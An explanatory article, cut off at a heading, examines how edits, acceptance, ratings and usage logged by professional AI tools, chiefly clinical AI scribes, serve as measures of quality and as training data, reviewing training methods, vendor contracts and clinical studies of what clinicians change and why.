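# User interaction signals in professional AI tools as measures of quality

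## How professional AI tools turn user behaviour into training data

Professional AI tools draft documents that people then take responsibility for, such as a visit note that a doctor signs, a contract that a lawyer sends, or a research report that an analyst files. The software can record whether these people edit the text, accept it unchanged, copy parts of it, or rate it, and whether they come back to the tool. Such a record becomes a *user signal* when someone treats it as evidence of how good the output was. Developers use user signals to monitor their products and, in some cases, to train the models behind them. More detail is public about clinical documentation than about any other field, because several makers of note-writing software have described their methods.

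### One visit, one log entry

An *ambient scribe* is software that records a clinical visit and drafts the note for the clinician to review. KFF Health News' *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist* describes one used at Jeannine Urban's 30-minute check-up in Media, Pennsylvania. Typically the patient gives verbal permission and a phone records the conversation. Urban's doctor, Dina Capalongo, now says her examination findings aloud so that the software can pick them up. While listening to the carotid artery, for example, she might say that she hears no bruit, a murmur that can point to atherosclerosis. The software leaves out small talk and arranges the rest under headings. At the end of the visit, Capalongo showed Urban the software's note, the *draft*, with sections for her history, the examination, and a plan for her rheumatoid arthritis and hot flashes.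 The doctor later reviews the draft, makes any needed changes and signs it, and the signed version, the *final text*, goes into the health record.

A medical visit documented by an AI scribe can leave the developer with three pieces of text: the context the model received (here the transcript and any patient history), the draft, and the final text. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical study of learning from edits, labels these x, y and y′. Suppose a 450-word draft contains the sentence "Refer to neurology and follow up in two weeks", but the doctor mentioned neither a referral nor a follow-up. KFF Health News gives both as examples of what scribes invent. If the doctor deletes those nine words, the *edit rate*, the share of the draft's words that the user changed, is 2%. The log shows the deletion but not the reason for it,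 and the entry would be the same if the doctor had said the sentence and then changed their mind.

Edits are one of five signals that recur across professional tools.

| Signal | What the user does | What a log entry can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Edits | Changes the draft before signing, sending or filing it | Draft and final text, or a count of the words or characters changed |
| Acceptance | Uses the draft as it stands | Two identical texts, so an edit rate of zero |
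| Copying | Copies all or part of an output into another program | The output, the passage copied, the time |
| Ratings | Gives stars or a thumb up or down, perhaps with a comment | The score, the comment, the output, the time |
| Continued use | Returns to the tool, or stops | An account and its dates of use, which give *retention*: the share of users still active after a given period |

Ratings require the user to do something extra. Abridge, a large American scribe company, puts a star button and a comment field at the bottom of each note in its web editor. Commure's *AI User Feedback* dashboard lists such entries with a timestamp and shows whether anyone has looked at them. The other four signals accumulate as people work, which is a large part of their appeal.

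### Why developers want these records

One reason to use user signals is that expert review takes so much time. In *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026), three nurse practitioners judged each of 25 edits to hospital discharge summaries. The 75 judgements took 22.5 hours, or 18 minutes each. *From Ambient Documentation to Clinical Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026), a write-up of a talk by an Abridge engineer, reports that the company handles conversations at a rate of 100 million a year. One 18-minute judgement per conversation would take 30 million hours, a year's full-time work for about 15,000 clinicians.

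Checking a modest random sample of clinical notes gives a decent estimate of a tool's average quality. But a developer also wants to know how the tool did last month for Spanish-speaking patients in cardiology clinics, and a small sample contains few of those notes. *Pioneering the Science of AI Evaluation*, a white paper from Abridge by Oberst, Liang and Lipton, argues that edits and ratings supply enough data for such comparisons. It also explains that expert audits are slow because an auditor has to work through a long transcript of an unfamiliar conversation to judge a single sentence.

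Clinical questions also lack an answer key. Asawa contrasts clinical reasoning with Sudoku, where solving is hard but checking a finished grid is easy. Checking a clinical answer can take nearly as much skill as producing it, and many differently worded answers can be valid. Instead of an answer key, Abridge uses a rubric, a list of the elements a good response should contain. Each rubric requires four clinicians. Two write versions independently, a third merges them, and a fourth checks the result. This process works for a benchmark but doesn't scale to daily traffic.

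The user is already an expert and is already reading the draft. Nabla, another scribe maker, points out that the clinician who held the visit reviews the note soon afterwards, with the same first-hand memory they would use to write it from scratch. A hired auditor doesn't have that memory. The user also has a reason to care. Misra and colleagues contrast this with ordinary preference data, for which developers pay annotators to compare two outputs that the annotators will never use. People who edit an email are about to send it, so it seems reasonable to expect some care from them.

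Users also find faults that no developer thought to test for. Oberst and colleagues report that clinicians' comments alerted Abridge to notes that misspelled newly released drugs, and to the problem of telling a parent from a patient when the patient is an infant. In *From Feedback to Checklists*, Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues (2025) turned user feedback into a checklist for grading notes. In their offline tests, it had broader coverage than a baseline checklist and predicted human ratings better. It is hard to think of another source that offers so much expert judgement on real tasks for almost nothing. Jeong and colleagues call clinician edits "in theory, ideal supervision", though they go on to show what can go wrong.

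### Three routes from the log to the model

A developer can train on the log in three basic ways, all of which Misra and colleagues describe for the same data. Here, p(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to text y given input x, and p_ref(y | x) is the same probability under the model that wrote the drafts.

The simplest method is *fine-tuning*, further training of an existing model on chosen examples, with the users' final texts as the examples. The developer minimises

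$$-\log p(y' \mid x)$$

averaged over the log. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so in practice this means raising the probability of each successive token in the text the user signed. The method assumes that the final text is a good example of what the model should have written given what it had. Both halves of that can fail. A user may repair the worst sentence and leave the rest, in which case the model learns to imitate a half-repaired text. Or a doctor may add a laboratory result that the model never saw, and Jeong and colleagues found that training on such additions made a model invent more.

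Another way is to treat each edit as a comparison. The final text and the draft form a *preference pair*, two outputs for one task with a label saying which is better. A standard technique called direct preference optimisation then minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y' \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)}-\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β is a constant that governs how far the model moves from its starting point. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of the final text, relative to where it started, by more than it raises that of the draft. This asks less of the user. The final text need not be good, only better than the draft.

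To prove that the method works, though, Misra and colleagues make two further assumptions about users. The first is that edits between two texts favour the better one by the same ratio as the ideal model does. If the ideal model would produce text A four times as often as text B, for example, then users shown B change it to A four times as often as users shown A change it to B. The second is that a user has some chance, however small, of arriving at the best text from any draft. Someone who signs without reading breaks the second assumption, since their final text is always the draft.

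The remaining method is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new drafts and a score tells it how good they are. The score here is an edit cost c, the number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate draft from final text. Real users can't score every trial draft, so the developer first trains a model f to predict the cost, by minimising the average of

$$\left(f(x,y)-c\right)^2$$

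over the log, and then trains the drafting model to minimise the expected value of

$$f(x,y)+\beta\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

on drafts it writes itself. The second term penalises drifting too far from the original model. With star ratings in place of edit cost, f becomes a *reward model*, which predicts the rating a draft would get, and training pushes the prediction up instead of down. Either way the assumption is that the number measures quality: the more a user changes, the worse the draft was. There is a further worry that f will be wrong about drafts unlike any in the log. The theoretical remedy is to use the most pessimistic cost estimate that still fits the data, which Misra and colleagues concede is impractical to compute in general.

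These methods differ most clearly in how they treat a draft the user accepts unchanged, which Misra and colleagues call an "empty edit". Fine-tuning on it teaches the model to repeat what it wrote. In preference training, the model learns nothing from it, because the two texts in the pair are identical and the bracket in the formula is zero whatever the model does. Reinforcement learning on edit cost gives the draft the best possible score. So if half of all users sign without reading, preference training on edits ignores their drafts, while reinforcement learning counts each one as a perfect result.

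This framework defines the best model as the one whose drafts users edit least, after accounting for the penalty on drift. The objective does not include correctness, so it favours correct drafts only to the extent that users edit errors.

Misra and colleagues tested the methods on two writing tasks with simulated users, each with a hidden preference that the model had to infer from edits. They combined the methods by training several models and using a selection algorithm to favour the one whose output users edited least. This combination did best across a range of settings. The results are useful evidence about learning a preference, but they provide little evidence about errors that users miss, because simulated users with a stable preference are a much easier test than doctors at the end of a long clinic.

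### Monitoring and training

Companies often use user signals for monitoring rather than training. They chart the signals, and a person decides what to do. Abridge compares versions of its specialty models on a live dashboard of star ratings and of how much clinicians edit, rewrite or restructure notes. Nabla's *Raising the bar for AI-powered clinical documentation* (2024) describes giving a new model to a fraction of users first and watching the number of edits, the characters added or removed, and the ratings before extending it to everyone. It calls the number of edits "an excellent passive indicator of quality". Training, by contrast, uses the log to change the model's weights directly, and usually nobody looks at the individual entries.

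Many companies do something in between. Doctors told Nabla that its software was failing to recognise the newer drugs Wegovy and Zepbound, and the company fixed this by updating its training set. The doctors' feedback led to the training, but a person first diagnosed the fault and chose the remedy.

Keeping edits out of the training data also offers less protection than it seems to. A company that builds ten candidate models and releases the one with the fewest edits has optimised for few edits, even if it never trained on them. This pressure is weaker than that of reinforcement learning because it acts on a handful of candidates, not on every draft. Other checks can also limit it. Oberst and colleagues describe one in which licensed clinicians compare notes from the old and new systems side by side, without knowing which is which, before any new model reaches users. Still, a flaw in the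 signal can distort the choice of which model to release as well as the training itself.

### What companies do, and what their contracts allow

In a KFF Health News report carried by HealthDay (2026) in May, Davis Liang, Abridge's director of applied science, said that after deploying a model "we monitor clinician edits, star ratings and free-text feedback". Abridge's technical blog divides feedback into explicit (stars, reported errors) and implicit (edits, follow-up questions). The company also uses automated grading by language models, which it has checked against clinicians' judgements. Liang's statement concerns monitoring, but Oberst and colleagues call edits "a rich signal for modeling purposes", which suggests use in model development, though they don't specify a method. Asawa reports that the company trains smaller models in-house, sometimes for a single section of a note, and links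 this to the data its conversations supply.

A company's contracts determine whether it may train on such data. Abridge's *Privacy Policy* does not cover customer data and refers instead to the agreements with each health system. One of these, the *Master Services Agreement (MSA)* for US government customers, is public. Under it, Abridge may not train models on customer data without written authorisation from the agency's contracting officer. But it may remove the patient identifiers and train on the remaining data, provided it uses the resulting models solely in connection with orders under the agreement. Its licence to the de-identified data is perpetual. Abridge's contracts with commercial customers may well have different terms.

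The same agreement makes customers and their users solely responsible for reviewing every output, and Abridge disclaims any duty to monitor what its service generates. This is slightly at odds with the public statements, although Abridge may still monitor outputs without a duty to do so. The clinician's review is therefore both the contractual safeguard against errors and the source of the data on quality. Customers also may not disclose their own evaluations of the service to third parties, except in studies for publication, which Abridge must see at least five days before submission.

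Microsoft is more explicit about training. *Frequently asked questions about Dragon Copilot*, Microsoft's page on its clinical scribe, states that the company de-identifies or pseudonymises data to improve AI models and keeps audio and transcripts for up to 90 days. *How Microsoft Dragon Copilot Uses The Azure Health Data Services De-Identification Service* (leakassab, 2025), a post on Microsoft's healthcare blog, refers to millions of transcripts and notes and lists model building among the uses. The most specific account is a Dragon Copilot privacy white paper attributed to Microsoft, but the copy consulted here is hosted outside the company's site and should be treated with some caution. According to that copy, Microsoft collects the clinician's changes along with the signed note, anonymises a selection of this material within 90 days, and trains its models only on the anonymised version,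 which it keeps even if the patient later withdraws consent.

Nabla's *Feedback* help page says the company uses feedback for both training and troubleshooting. According to its *Trust Center*, however, Nabla stores no audio unless clinicians choose to share some, and it deletes notes after 14 days unless the customer sets another period. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* offers clinicians a model notice telling patients that the recording will be deleted once the clinician has checked the notes. These rules protect patients, but without the recording, nobody can establish later whether an edit corrected an error or introduced one.

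Law firms have confidential information to protect, and their software suppliers promise them more. Harvey, which makes a widely sold legal drafting and research tool, promises in its *Privacy Center*, as updated in July 2026, not to use customer data or content to train models or improve its products. It also binds its AI suppliers to similar terms. Harvey defines the protected material as uploaded documents, queries and outputs, without mentioning ratings or usage counts.

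Microsoft may use optional feedback to improve 365 Copilot, its assistant for general office work, but states that this feedback does not train the underlying language models. For Dynamics 365 and Power Platform, Microsoft trains its own models on prompts and responses only if the customer's administrator opts in. The public evidence on training from user edits therefore comes overwhelmingly from medicine, where de-identification gives developers a legal way to use the data, and its conclusions may not apply to legal work.

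### Correctness, usefulness and approval

A user signal could track a draft note's *correctness*, its *usefulness*, or the user's *approval* of it. A note is correct if it matches what happened in the visit and meets the standards of the profession. Another clinician with the recording could check most of this without asking the user. A note is useful if the draft helped the user do their job faster or better. Approval is the user's own verdict, expressed in a star rating or simply by signing the note.

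Doctors' approval of AI scribes and the quality of the notes often go together, but not reliably. Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist at Kaiser Permanente, told KFF Health News that Abridge's scribe misses emotional tone. With a manic patient, how something is said can matter more than what is said, so a note could report every statement accurately and still be of little use to him. He also finds that correcting the notes takes time he can't spare. More widely, there is real disagreement about the quality of scribe notes, but much less about whether doctors like them. The same report, carried by HealthDay, cites a study of five hospitals in which the heaviest users of scribes saved more than half an hour of work a day, and interview studies in which clinicians were broadly positive. It also cites a comparison of 11 scribes for the Veterans Health Administration, across five simulated scenarios,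 in which the software's notes were worse than human ones, with omissions a particular concern. But Kevin Johnson of the University of Pennsylvania Health System told KFF Health News that studies generally find scribe notes at least as good as traditional ones.

A user can approve a draft sincerely and leave it unedited even when it contains a serious error. For example, an AI tool adds a neurology referral that the doctor never intended to a clinical note. The doctor, running late, skims the draft, misses the sentence, signs the note and gives it five stars. The rating is sincere because the draft saved ten minutes of typing. The log shows an edit rate of zero, although the patient's record now contains the invented referral.

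## Edits: what the difference between draft and final text measures

When a doctor signs a draft unchanged without noticing that it contains an invented referral, the edit rate is zero. More often, clinicians change something, and developers treat the size of the change as a measure of the draft's quality. How well this measure works depends on how developers count the changes and why clinicians make them.

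### Counting the changes

The usual count is the *Levenshtein distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. The units can be characters or words. A program finds it by filling in a table. If D(i, j) is the distance between the first i units of the draft y and the first j units of the final text y′, then

$$D(i,j)=\min\{D(i-1,j)+1,\;\; D(i,j-1)+1,\;\; D(i-1,j-1)+[y_i\neq y'_j]\}$$

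The three options are to delete a unit of the draft, insert a unit of the final text, or pair a unit of the draft with a unit of the final text. The square bracket is 0 if the paired units match and 1 if they don't. The table starts from D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j, and its last cell holds the distance between the whole texts. By this count, changing "denies" to "reports" takes five character edits or one word edit.

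Long texts attract more edits than short ones, so researchers usually divide by length. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, divided by the length of the longer text:

$$\frac{D(|y|,|y'|)}{\max(|y|,|y'|)}$$

This normalised distance always lies between 0 and 1, but other formulas are in use. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, tested a scribe whose vendor divides word-level edits by the number of words in the final note. If a doctor cuts a 400-word draft to 150 words and changes nothing else, the 250 deletions are 62.5% of the longer text but 167% of the final note. Two companies could therefore publish very different edit rates for the same edits.

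Machine translation researchers have long used a similar measure. *Translation edit rate* counts the edits that turn a machine's translation into a reference translation and divides by the length of the reference. In one variant, a person creates the reference by correcting the machine's output with as few changes as possible. Each edit therefore marks something the editor thought was wrong, whereas clinicians can change whatever they like.

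Suppose a doctor makes two edits to a 400-word draft note. The first changes "Patient denies chest pain" to "Patient reports chest pain". This replaces only 0.25% of the words but corrects a finding that could send the patient to hospital. The second moves a 60-word paragraph of social history from the top of the note to the end, which changes no facts. Levenshtein distance has no operation for moving text, so it counts the move as 60 deletions and 60 insertions. That is 30% of the note, and 120 times the count for the corrected finding. Translation edit rate counts a move as one edit however long the passage is, so the two changes count equally. This is more reasonable but still wrong, because the corrected finding matters far more than the paragraph's position.

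Small and colleagues also tried to measure changes in meaning. They used a language model trained on clinical notes to turn each text into a list of numbers, and compared the lists before and after editing. Doctors who edited AI-written summaries changed 31.5% of the text by normalised distance but only 2.4% of the meaning by this method. A change of layout should have little effect on the second figure. But the lists mostly capture a document's topic, so the method may well miss an edit that keeps the topic and reverses the meaning, such as changing "patient reports chest pain" to "patient denies chest pain".

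A more useful unit is the *atomic edit*, the smallest change to a text that serves one intention of the user. Suppose a doctor changes "She's doing okay on Keppra one pump BID" to "Patient reports stable condition on Keppra 500 mg BID". (Keppra is an epilepsy drug, and BID means twice a day.) This is six word edits but only two atomic edits, because four of the word edits put conversation into chart language and the other two correct the dose. Similarly, correcting a patient's pronoun in ten places is ten word edits but one atomic edit. With atomic edits, a developer can count wrong doses separately from informal phrasing and weight them differently. The drawback is that a person or model has to infer the user's intention, which the log doesn't record.

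### Do worse drafts get more edits?

A pilot by Taylor and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, came close to answering this. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians used a scribe to create 7,545 notes. They rated 356 of the drafts for errors, usually on the day of the visit, and scored each error from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk of harm if left uncorrected). They found omissions in 18% of these drafts, invented content in 11.5%, and details from the visit that were misreported or should have been left out in 9.3%. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had at least one error scored 4 or 5. One draft told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, and another wrongly recorded diabetes.

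The vendor supplied note-level edit data for only 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words per note and left 14.9% of the notes unedited.

The pilot does not link edit rate to error, because Taylor and colleagues report the ratings and the edit data separately and say they are now looking at how the two correlate. Their breakdown by specialty is weak evidence against the idea that heavy editing means many errors. The ear, nose and throat surgeons had the highest median edit rate, 34.4%, yet they found nothing wrong with any of the 26 drafts they rated. Internal medicine physicians had a median edit rate of 9.5%, and some of their drafts scored as low as 1.4 out of 4 for quality. The evidence is weak because there were only three surgeons and the rated notes may not be the ones with edit data.

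The study by Small and colleagues is a better test, because the same doctors edited texts from two sources. It used 100 hospital admissions, each with one summary by the patient's own physicians and another by an AI tool built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Trainee doctors read the patient's record for ten minutes and then had three minutes to improve each summary, without knowing its source. They changed 31.5% of the average AI summary and 44.8% of the average physician summary. Senior physicians then compared the edited versions.

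Small and colleagues take the lower edit rate as a sign that the AI summaries were better. The senior physicians agreed that they were more complete, but not that they were more accurate. In 52 of 200 comparisons, they judged that the edited physician summary had less invented or erroneous content; they favored the AI summary in 19 and rated the two equal in 129. Most of the differences were slight, and some arose because a workaround for the older models' limited input length scrambled the order of events. But the drafts that needed less editing ended up with more errors, so a developer who relied on edit rate alone would have wrongly concluded that the AI summaries were more accurate.

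Some evidence also supports edit rates. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians at the Mayo Clinic rated replies to 51 patient messages. The drafts came from the tool built into Epic, a widely used health record system, and from two systems that the clinic manages itself. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5 for quality and 2.38 out of 4 for the editing they seemed to need. The clinic's own systems averaged 4.27 and 4.39 for quality, and 1.46 and 1.41 for editing. The clinicians therefore expected to do less editing on the drafts they rated higher.

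This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use edits to choose between products, but nobody measured actual edits. The same people also gave both scores, so a good general impression could have raised both. The systems differed most in completeness and empathy and less in correctness. The clinicians also agreed least about correctness, with a score of 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Editing effort may therefore be a decent guide to which drafts clinicians find useful but a much poorer guide to which drafts are correct.

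### What clinicians change, and why

*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined edited notes from 200 visits at the University of California, Irvine, covering 73 clinicians, 33 specialties and two commercial scribes. A program found 1,804 insertions, deletions and replacements, which the researchers grouped into 713 "edit units", each the smallest run of whole sentences that contains a change. Unlike a single insertion, deletion or replacement, a unit can serve several intentions, so it could receive several labels.

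Edits most often involved clinical content. Tests, procedures or orders were touched in 40.0% of units, symptoms in 30.3%, medication in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. Only 11.6% involved terminology and 7.2% tone or certainty. The labels record the subject of an edit, so they don't show whether most edits corrected errors. Changing "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy" counts as a diagnosis edit, even though "epilepsy" may have been correct. The researchers had no recordings and didn't check whether the drafts or the final notes were correct.

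The boundaries between categories are also unclear. One edit classed as a change from lay language to medical terms replaced "a disintegrating disc" with "a bulging disc", which is arguably a different finding. The eight trained coders who labelled the edits reached only moderate agreement, at 0.57 on the same kind of scale. Inferring the intention behind an edit will be even harder than labelling what it is about.

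Most editing, by volume, is cutting. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts and final texts for 71,173 note sections from the same health system, using a dictionary that pairs lay terms with clinical ones, such as "high blood pressure" with "hypertension". Lay terms fell by 28.1% and clinical terms by 29.1%. Clinical terms should have become more common if clinicians were mainly replacing lay terms with them. Direct swaps from the dictionary explained only about 1.2% of the deleted lay terms.

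A group with several of the same members interviewed 30 clinicians who use Abridge's scribe at Irvine about why they edit its drafts. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 17 of the 30 mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record. More mentioned adding detail that their specialty needs (25), meeting billing and legal requirements (25), or making the note more professional and easier to review (26). These are counts of people, not edits, and the interviewers had shown everyone examples of common edits, which may have prompted some of the answers. Even so, the answers are a reason not to assume that an edit corrects an error.

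Some of the accuracy problems were serious. One scribe draft gave a patient a history of transplant that belonged to the patient's spouse. Another included a discussion of someone else's chemotherapy order that took place when a nurse came into the room. Other edits had little to do with what happened in the visit. A neurosurgeon makes sure the note states how many weeks of physical therapy the patient has tried, because insurers want to see this before they approve an operation. Another doctor asks patients about black stool but wants the note to use the medical term and say "denies melena".

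Edits that would look alike in a log can also have different causes. Clinicians often insert a word like "likely" before a diagnosis. One told the interviewers that the software writes a diagnosis as definite when the clinician says "possibly", so the edit corrects an error. Another said they write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" as legal protection in case they turn out to be wrong.

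Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, looked for this pattern in 62,811 note sections, using a list of 536 hedging terms. In the passages they rewrote, clinicians removed 6,990 of these terms and added 10,381. The most common swap was from "likely" to "possibly". The researchers conclude that editing tends to make notes more tentative.

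But editing also lengthened sections with any hedging, from an average of 12.75 words to 19.80, which works out to about 5.5 hedges per 100 words before editing and 5.3 after. The researchers also report that 3,440 sections became less certain and 2,516 more certain, but lengthening a section tends to make it count as less certain, because most terms on the list express doubt. The shift toward caution is therefore probably weaker than the raw totals suggest. We can't tell from the study how often the added caution corrected an overconfident draft.

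Edits to messages for patients show a similar mixture. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors in India answered 144 questions about cataract surgery by writing from scratch, editing an AI draft, and telling the AI how to change its draft. The edited answers contained 63 deletions, 43 additions, 27 corrections and 9 rewordings. Many deletions removed true but unnecessary detail, such as closing advice to consult a doctor. Other edits adapted the answers to India, for example by changing dollars to rupees.

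Some of the corrections fixed real mistakes. One draft advised six hours of fasting, which one of the doctors said was wrong for an operation usually done under local anaesthetic. Another told patients that surgeons don't put a needle in the eye. One doctor rewrote that sentence to say that needles are a standard part of some steps, while another had it deleted. The two edits differ in size even though the error was the same, and the deletion leaves nothing in the final text to show what was wrong. The doctors also kept some advice that they disagreed with, because it was "not completely wrong".

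### Differences between editors

The size of an edit depends heavily on who makes it. In the Davis pilot, physicians' average edit rates ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, though they all used the same scribe. Different patients and specialties could explain part of this, but personal habit must account for much of a gap that wide.

Cho and colleagues sorted 207 clinicians into three groups by how much they changed the lay terms in their drafts. Most, 175, were moderate editors who removed an average of 16.5 lay terms per section. Another 28 removed an average of 133.2, which suggests they were rewriting whole sections. The remaining four didn't change the lay terms. The mix did not differ significantly between medical, surgical and primary care specialties. These figures measure terminology, not errors, so they can't show which group edited best.

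A small group can dominate an average. If each clinician is weighted equally, the 28 heavy editors, who make up 13.5% of the clinicians, account for about 56% of the total reduction in lay terms. A developer testing a new model on a fraction of users could see the edit rate jump because two or three heavy editors happened to be in the trial. Comparing each clinician with their own past record would remove much of this noise.

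It would not remove all of it, because habits change. Taylor and colleagues suggest that hospitals track the shares of heavily edited and unedited notes to catch changes in how vigilantly physicians review them. This is sensible, but it uses the edit rate to measure physicians, while developers use it to measure the model. A falling edit rate could mean that the drafts have improved or that physicians have stopped reading them closely.

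### Estimating edits that nobody made

When a tool is not yet in use there are no edits to count, and some researchers estimate them instead. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, worked with 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians on the message portal of a large academic hospital. They asked how far a clinician would have to edit an AI draft to arrive at a reply that a clinician had written independently. A language model splits the clinician's reply into sentences and looks for each one's content in the draft. Content that appears in both is a match (M). Content only in the reply is an expected addition (A), and content only in the draft is an expected deletion (E). This gives three scores:

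$$\text{precision}=\frac{M}{M+E},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{M}{M+A},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and recall is the share of the reply that the draft already supplies. On a test set of 300 real messages, answered by paid clinicians who had time to write good replies, three small open models averaged 0.07 precision and 0.26 recall. Taken literally, these scores mean a clinician would delete 93% of the draft and then write three-quarters of the reply. Further training on 144,000 of the portal conversations raised precision to 0.15 but lowered recall to 0.16.

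These figures almost certainly overstate real editing, because they assume that a clinician would turn every draft into the reply they would have written unaided, when people often accept a different but adequate answer. When the researchers compared only broad themes, such as empathy or questions about symptoms, precision rose to 0.49 and recall to 0.74, so the drafts often raised similar themes with different content. The total number of conversations is also a poor guide to the size of the test, because nearly all of them served as training data and each test set held at most 300 messages.

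Still, comparing the draft with the final text can reveal faults that a check for false statements would miss. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who was taking a drug for acid reflux and had constant nausea. The AI suggested that the medication might call for a change of diet. The physician asked whether she might be pregnant. The AI's draft was a poor reply because it left out that question, even if everything in it was true.

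Dartmouth also reports that adapting the models to how clinicians communicate cut editing by 26%, again an estimate from comparing texts. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that a draft brings a substantial benefit only if physicians need to edit less than 30% of it, and that at 75% they might be quicker starting from scratch. The Indian eye doctors were actually timed. They took 52 seconds to write an answer from scratch and 28 seconds on average when they started from an AI draft they could edit directly. But the answers they did edit took 50 seconds, so nearly all the saving came from drafts they left unchanged. So whether a user edits a draft at all is quite informative about its *usefulness*, at least for short messages.

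### Do edits make the text better?

Everything so far assumes that the final text is better than the draft. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tests this assumption. g-AMIE, a Google research tool, interviews a patient by text message without giving medical advice. It then drafts a clinical note, including a diagnosis and plan, and a message to the patient. An overseeing physician reviews and edits both before deciding whether to send the message.

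The researchers ran g-AMIE on 60 scenarios with actors as patients. Two comparison groups, one of early-career physicians and one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, interviewed the same actors and wrote their own drafts. The overseeing physicians did not know who or what had conducted each interview. Independent physicians, who had the correct diagnosis and next steps for each scenario, then rated the notes before and after editing.

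The overseeing physicians edited often. They thought about 40% of sections across all three sources had a clinically significant reason for an edit, rising to 50% for the plan section of g-AMIE's notes. Yet the independent raters found no statistically significant gain from the edits in the quality of care measures, including the appropriateness of the diagnoses and management plans. For g-AMIE's notes, the reported percentages imply that editing improved the diagnosis in 4 of the 60 scenarios, made it worse in 13, and made no difference in 43. If a developer had turned these edits into preference pairs, treating the edited version as better, about three times as many pairs would have favored the worse diagnosis as the better one.

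Several explanations are possible. Physicians often shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for instance by deleting its justification for the diagnosis, and the raters may have valued that material. Vedadi and colleagues also suggest that editors and raters had different readers in mind, since a note has to serve the patient, the next doctor and the billing department. They question the rating scales, which researchers developed for notes written by humans.

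The quality of g-AMIE's original drafts also matters. Its first-choice diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios, against 53.3% for the early-career physicians. When the overseers edited those physicians' notes, they improved the diagnosis in 20% of cases. Edits may improve drafts less as the drafts get better, which would be a problem for anyone planning to rely on edits with stronger models.

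Edits may still be useful despite this result. A separate review of the notes found that the overseers consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up, so the overall scores may not reflect some good edits. With sixty scenarios, the study could also have missed a small benefit. The cases were simulated, the study covered one AI system, and the physicians were new to this way of working.

The study differs most from ordinary use of an ambient scribe in that the overseers had never met the patient. They worked from a transcript, so their edits reflected clinical judgement and careful reading. A doctor who uses a scribe was in the room and may remember that the pain was in the left knee, not the right. The study gives good reason to doubt edits based on judgement, but it has little bearing on corrections based on first-hand memory.

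### Telling error from taste and new information

Classifying most kinds of edit requires comparing the draft and the final text with the context. For an AI scribe, the context is the transcript and any patient history it received.

| What the user does | When it is evidence of error | When it is taste | When it is new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes a name, dose, side of the body or speaker | The context supports the user's version | Both versions mean the same, as with a brand name and its generic name | The user takes the correct value from a source the model never saw |
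| Deletes a statement | Nobody said it, or it concerns someone else | It is true but too long or already in the record | A later result has made it out of date |
| Adds "likely" or "possible" | The clinician was tentative during the visit | The clinician hedges by habit or for legal protection | A test has since cast doubt on the diagnosis |
| Adds a finding | The clinician said it aloud and the draft left it out | The specialty or insurer expects a detail that most notes omit | The clinician saw or felt it but never said it |
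| Reorders, shortens or rephrases | The draft's wording or position changed the meaning, for example by presenting a diagnosis as the patient's own claim | In nearly all other cases | Rarely |

The best evidence of error is an edit that changes a specific fact when the context supports the user's version and contradicts the draft. If the context is compatible with both versions, the edit more likely reflects taste. An *ungrounded* edit adds something the model could not have known, so it isn't evidence that the model used its context poorly, though it may be a good reason to give the tool access to more of the patient's record. Training on ungrounded edits can also teach a model to invent facts.

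If speech recognition gets a drug's name wrong, the transcript and the draft will contain the same error, and the doctor's correct edit will look unsupported when checked against the transcript. Only the recording can show which name was spoken, and many providers delete it soon after the visit.

Edits made for taste take time, so they belong in a measure of how useful a draft was. A company can use its overall edit rate as a rough indicator of workload, provided it compares similar kinds of drafts. To measure correctness, it should count only the edits that fix errors and weight each one by the harm the error could have done. This count would still miss the errors that users didn't notice.

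## Acceptance: how unchanged drafts reward convenience over correctness

Acceptance, the use of a draft without any change, is easy to log and doesn't require anyone to interpret edits. Treating it as a sign of correctness assumes that professionals read the draft, notice any errors, and correct them because they are responsible for the final text.

People often rely on this argument without spelling it out. *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice*, a non-randomised controlled trial, treats a fall in revisions as a sign that an AI writing tool did no harm to the documentation. The average revision count fell from 1.36 to 1.26 among physicians who started using the tool, which was not significantly different from the change among physicians without it (1.27 to 1.23). But even a clear fall would have shown only that the documents went through fewer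 revisions.

### Whether users read the draft

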